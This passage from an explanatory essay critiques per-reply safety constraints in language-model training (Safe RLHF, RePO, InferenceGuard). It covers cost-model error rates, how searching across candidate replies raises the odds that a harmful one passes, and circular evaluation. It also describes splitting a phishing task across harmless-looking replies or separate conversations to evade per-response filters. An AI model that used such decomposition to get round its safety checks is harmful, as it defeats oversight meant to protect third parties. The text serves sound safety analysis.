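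The proof also requires that costs never be negative. Ji and colleagues call this assumption natural for language models, but many of their measured average costs are negative. If a harmless opening has a cost of −6, the remaining budget grows from 10 to 16, ignoring discounting, and a harmful passage with a cost of 15 then fits within it. Setting negative costs to zero, as RePO does, would prevent this increase.

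### What a limit on every reply depends on

How well a limit on every reply works depends on the accuracy of the cost model that scores the replies. Dai and colleagues report that their cost model classified 84.5% to 95.6% of test replies correctly as safe or unsafe, depending on the round. Suppose a cost model is right 86% of the time for both harmful and harmless replies, and 10% of a language model's replies are harmful. If a filter passes only replies with a cost of zero or less, every reply that reaches a user meets the limit, but 1.8% of them are harmful. The filter also blocks 14% of the harmless replies.

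Searching for a reply that passes makes such errors more likely to matter. If every candidate reply to a dangerous prompt is harmful and the cost model misses each with probability 14%, at least one of ten passes 78% of the time. That figure assumes the errors are independent, but similar replies probably share some errors, which would lower it. However, training and search also favour replies with high reward, so they may well favour a detailed harmful reply that the cost model misses over a harmless refusal.

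Testing a method with the same cost model that guided it cannot reveal these errors, and InferenceGuard's safety rates and RePO's rate of 96% both come from such tests. Measurements of the same language model can also differ widely. Beaver-v3 gave harmful replies to 2.45% of prompts according to Dai and colleagues' annotators, while 24% of its replies exceeded the budget in Ji and colleagues' tests, which used different prompts and a different criterion. The annotators are also an imperfect standard, since their agreement on safety was only 66.5%.

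Some harm appears only across several replies. A user who wants to trick a company's employee into revealing a password might ask for a summary of the employee's public posts, then a friendly email in a manager's style, then the text of a login page. Each reply could be harmless by itself and so meet the per-response limit. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Safe RLHF covers only single-turn conversations and suggest extending it to longer conversations.

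Even if the whole conversation were treated as one episode, the cost model would have to score it as a whole, because adding up the costs of three individually harmless replies would give a low total. Even then, a user could ask each question in a new conversation, and the cost model would never receive the three replies together.
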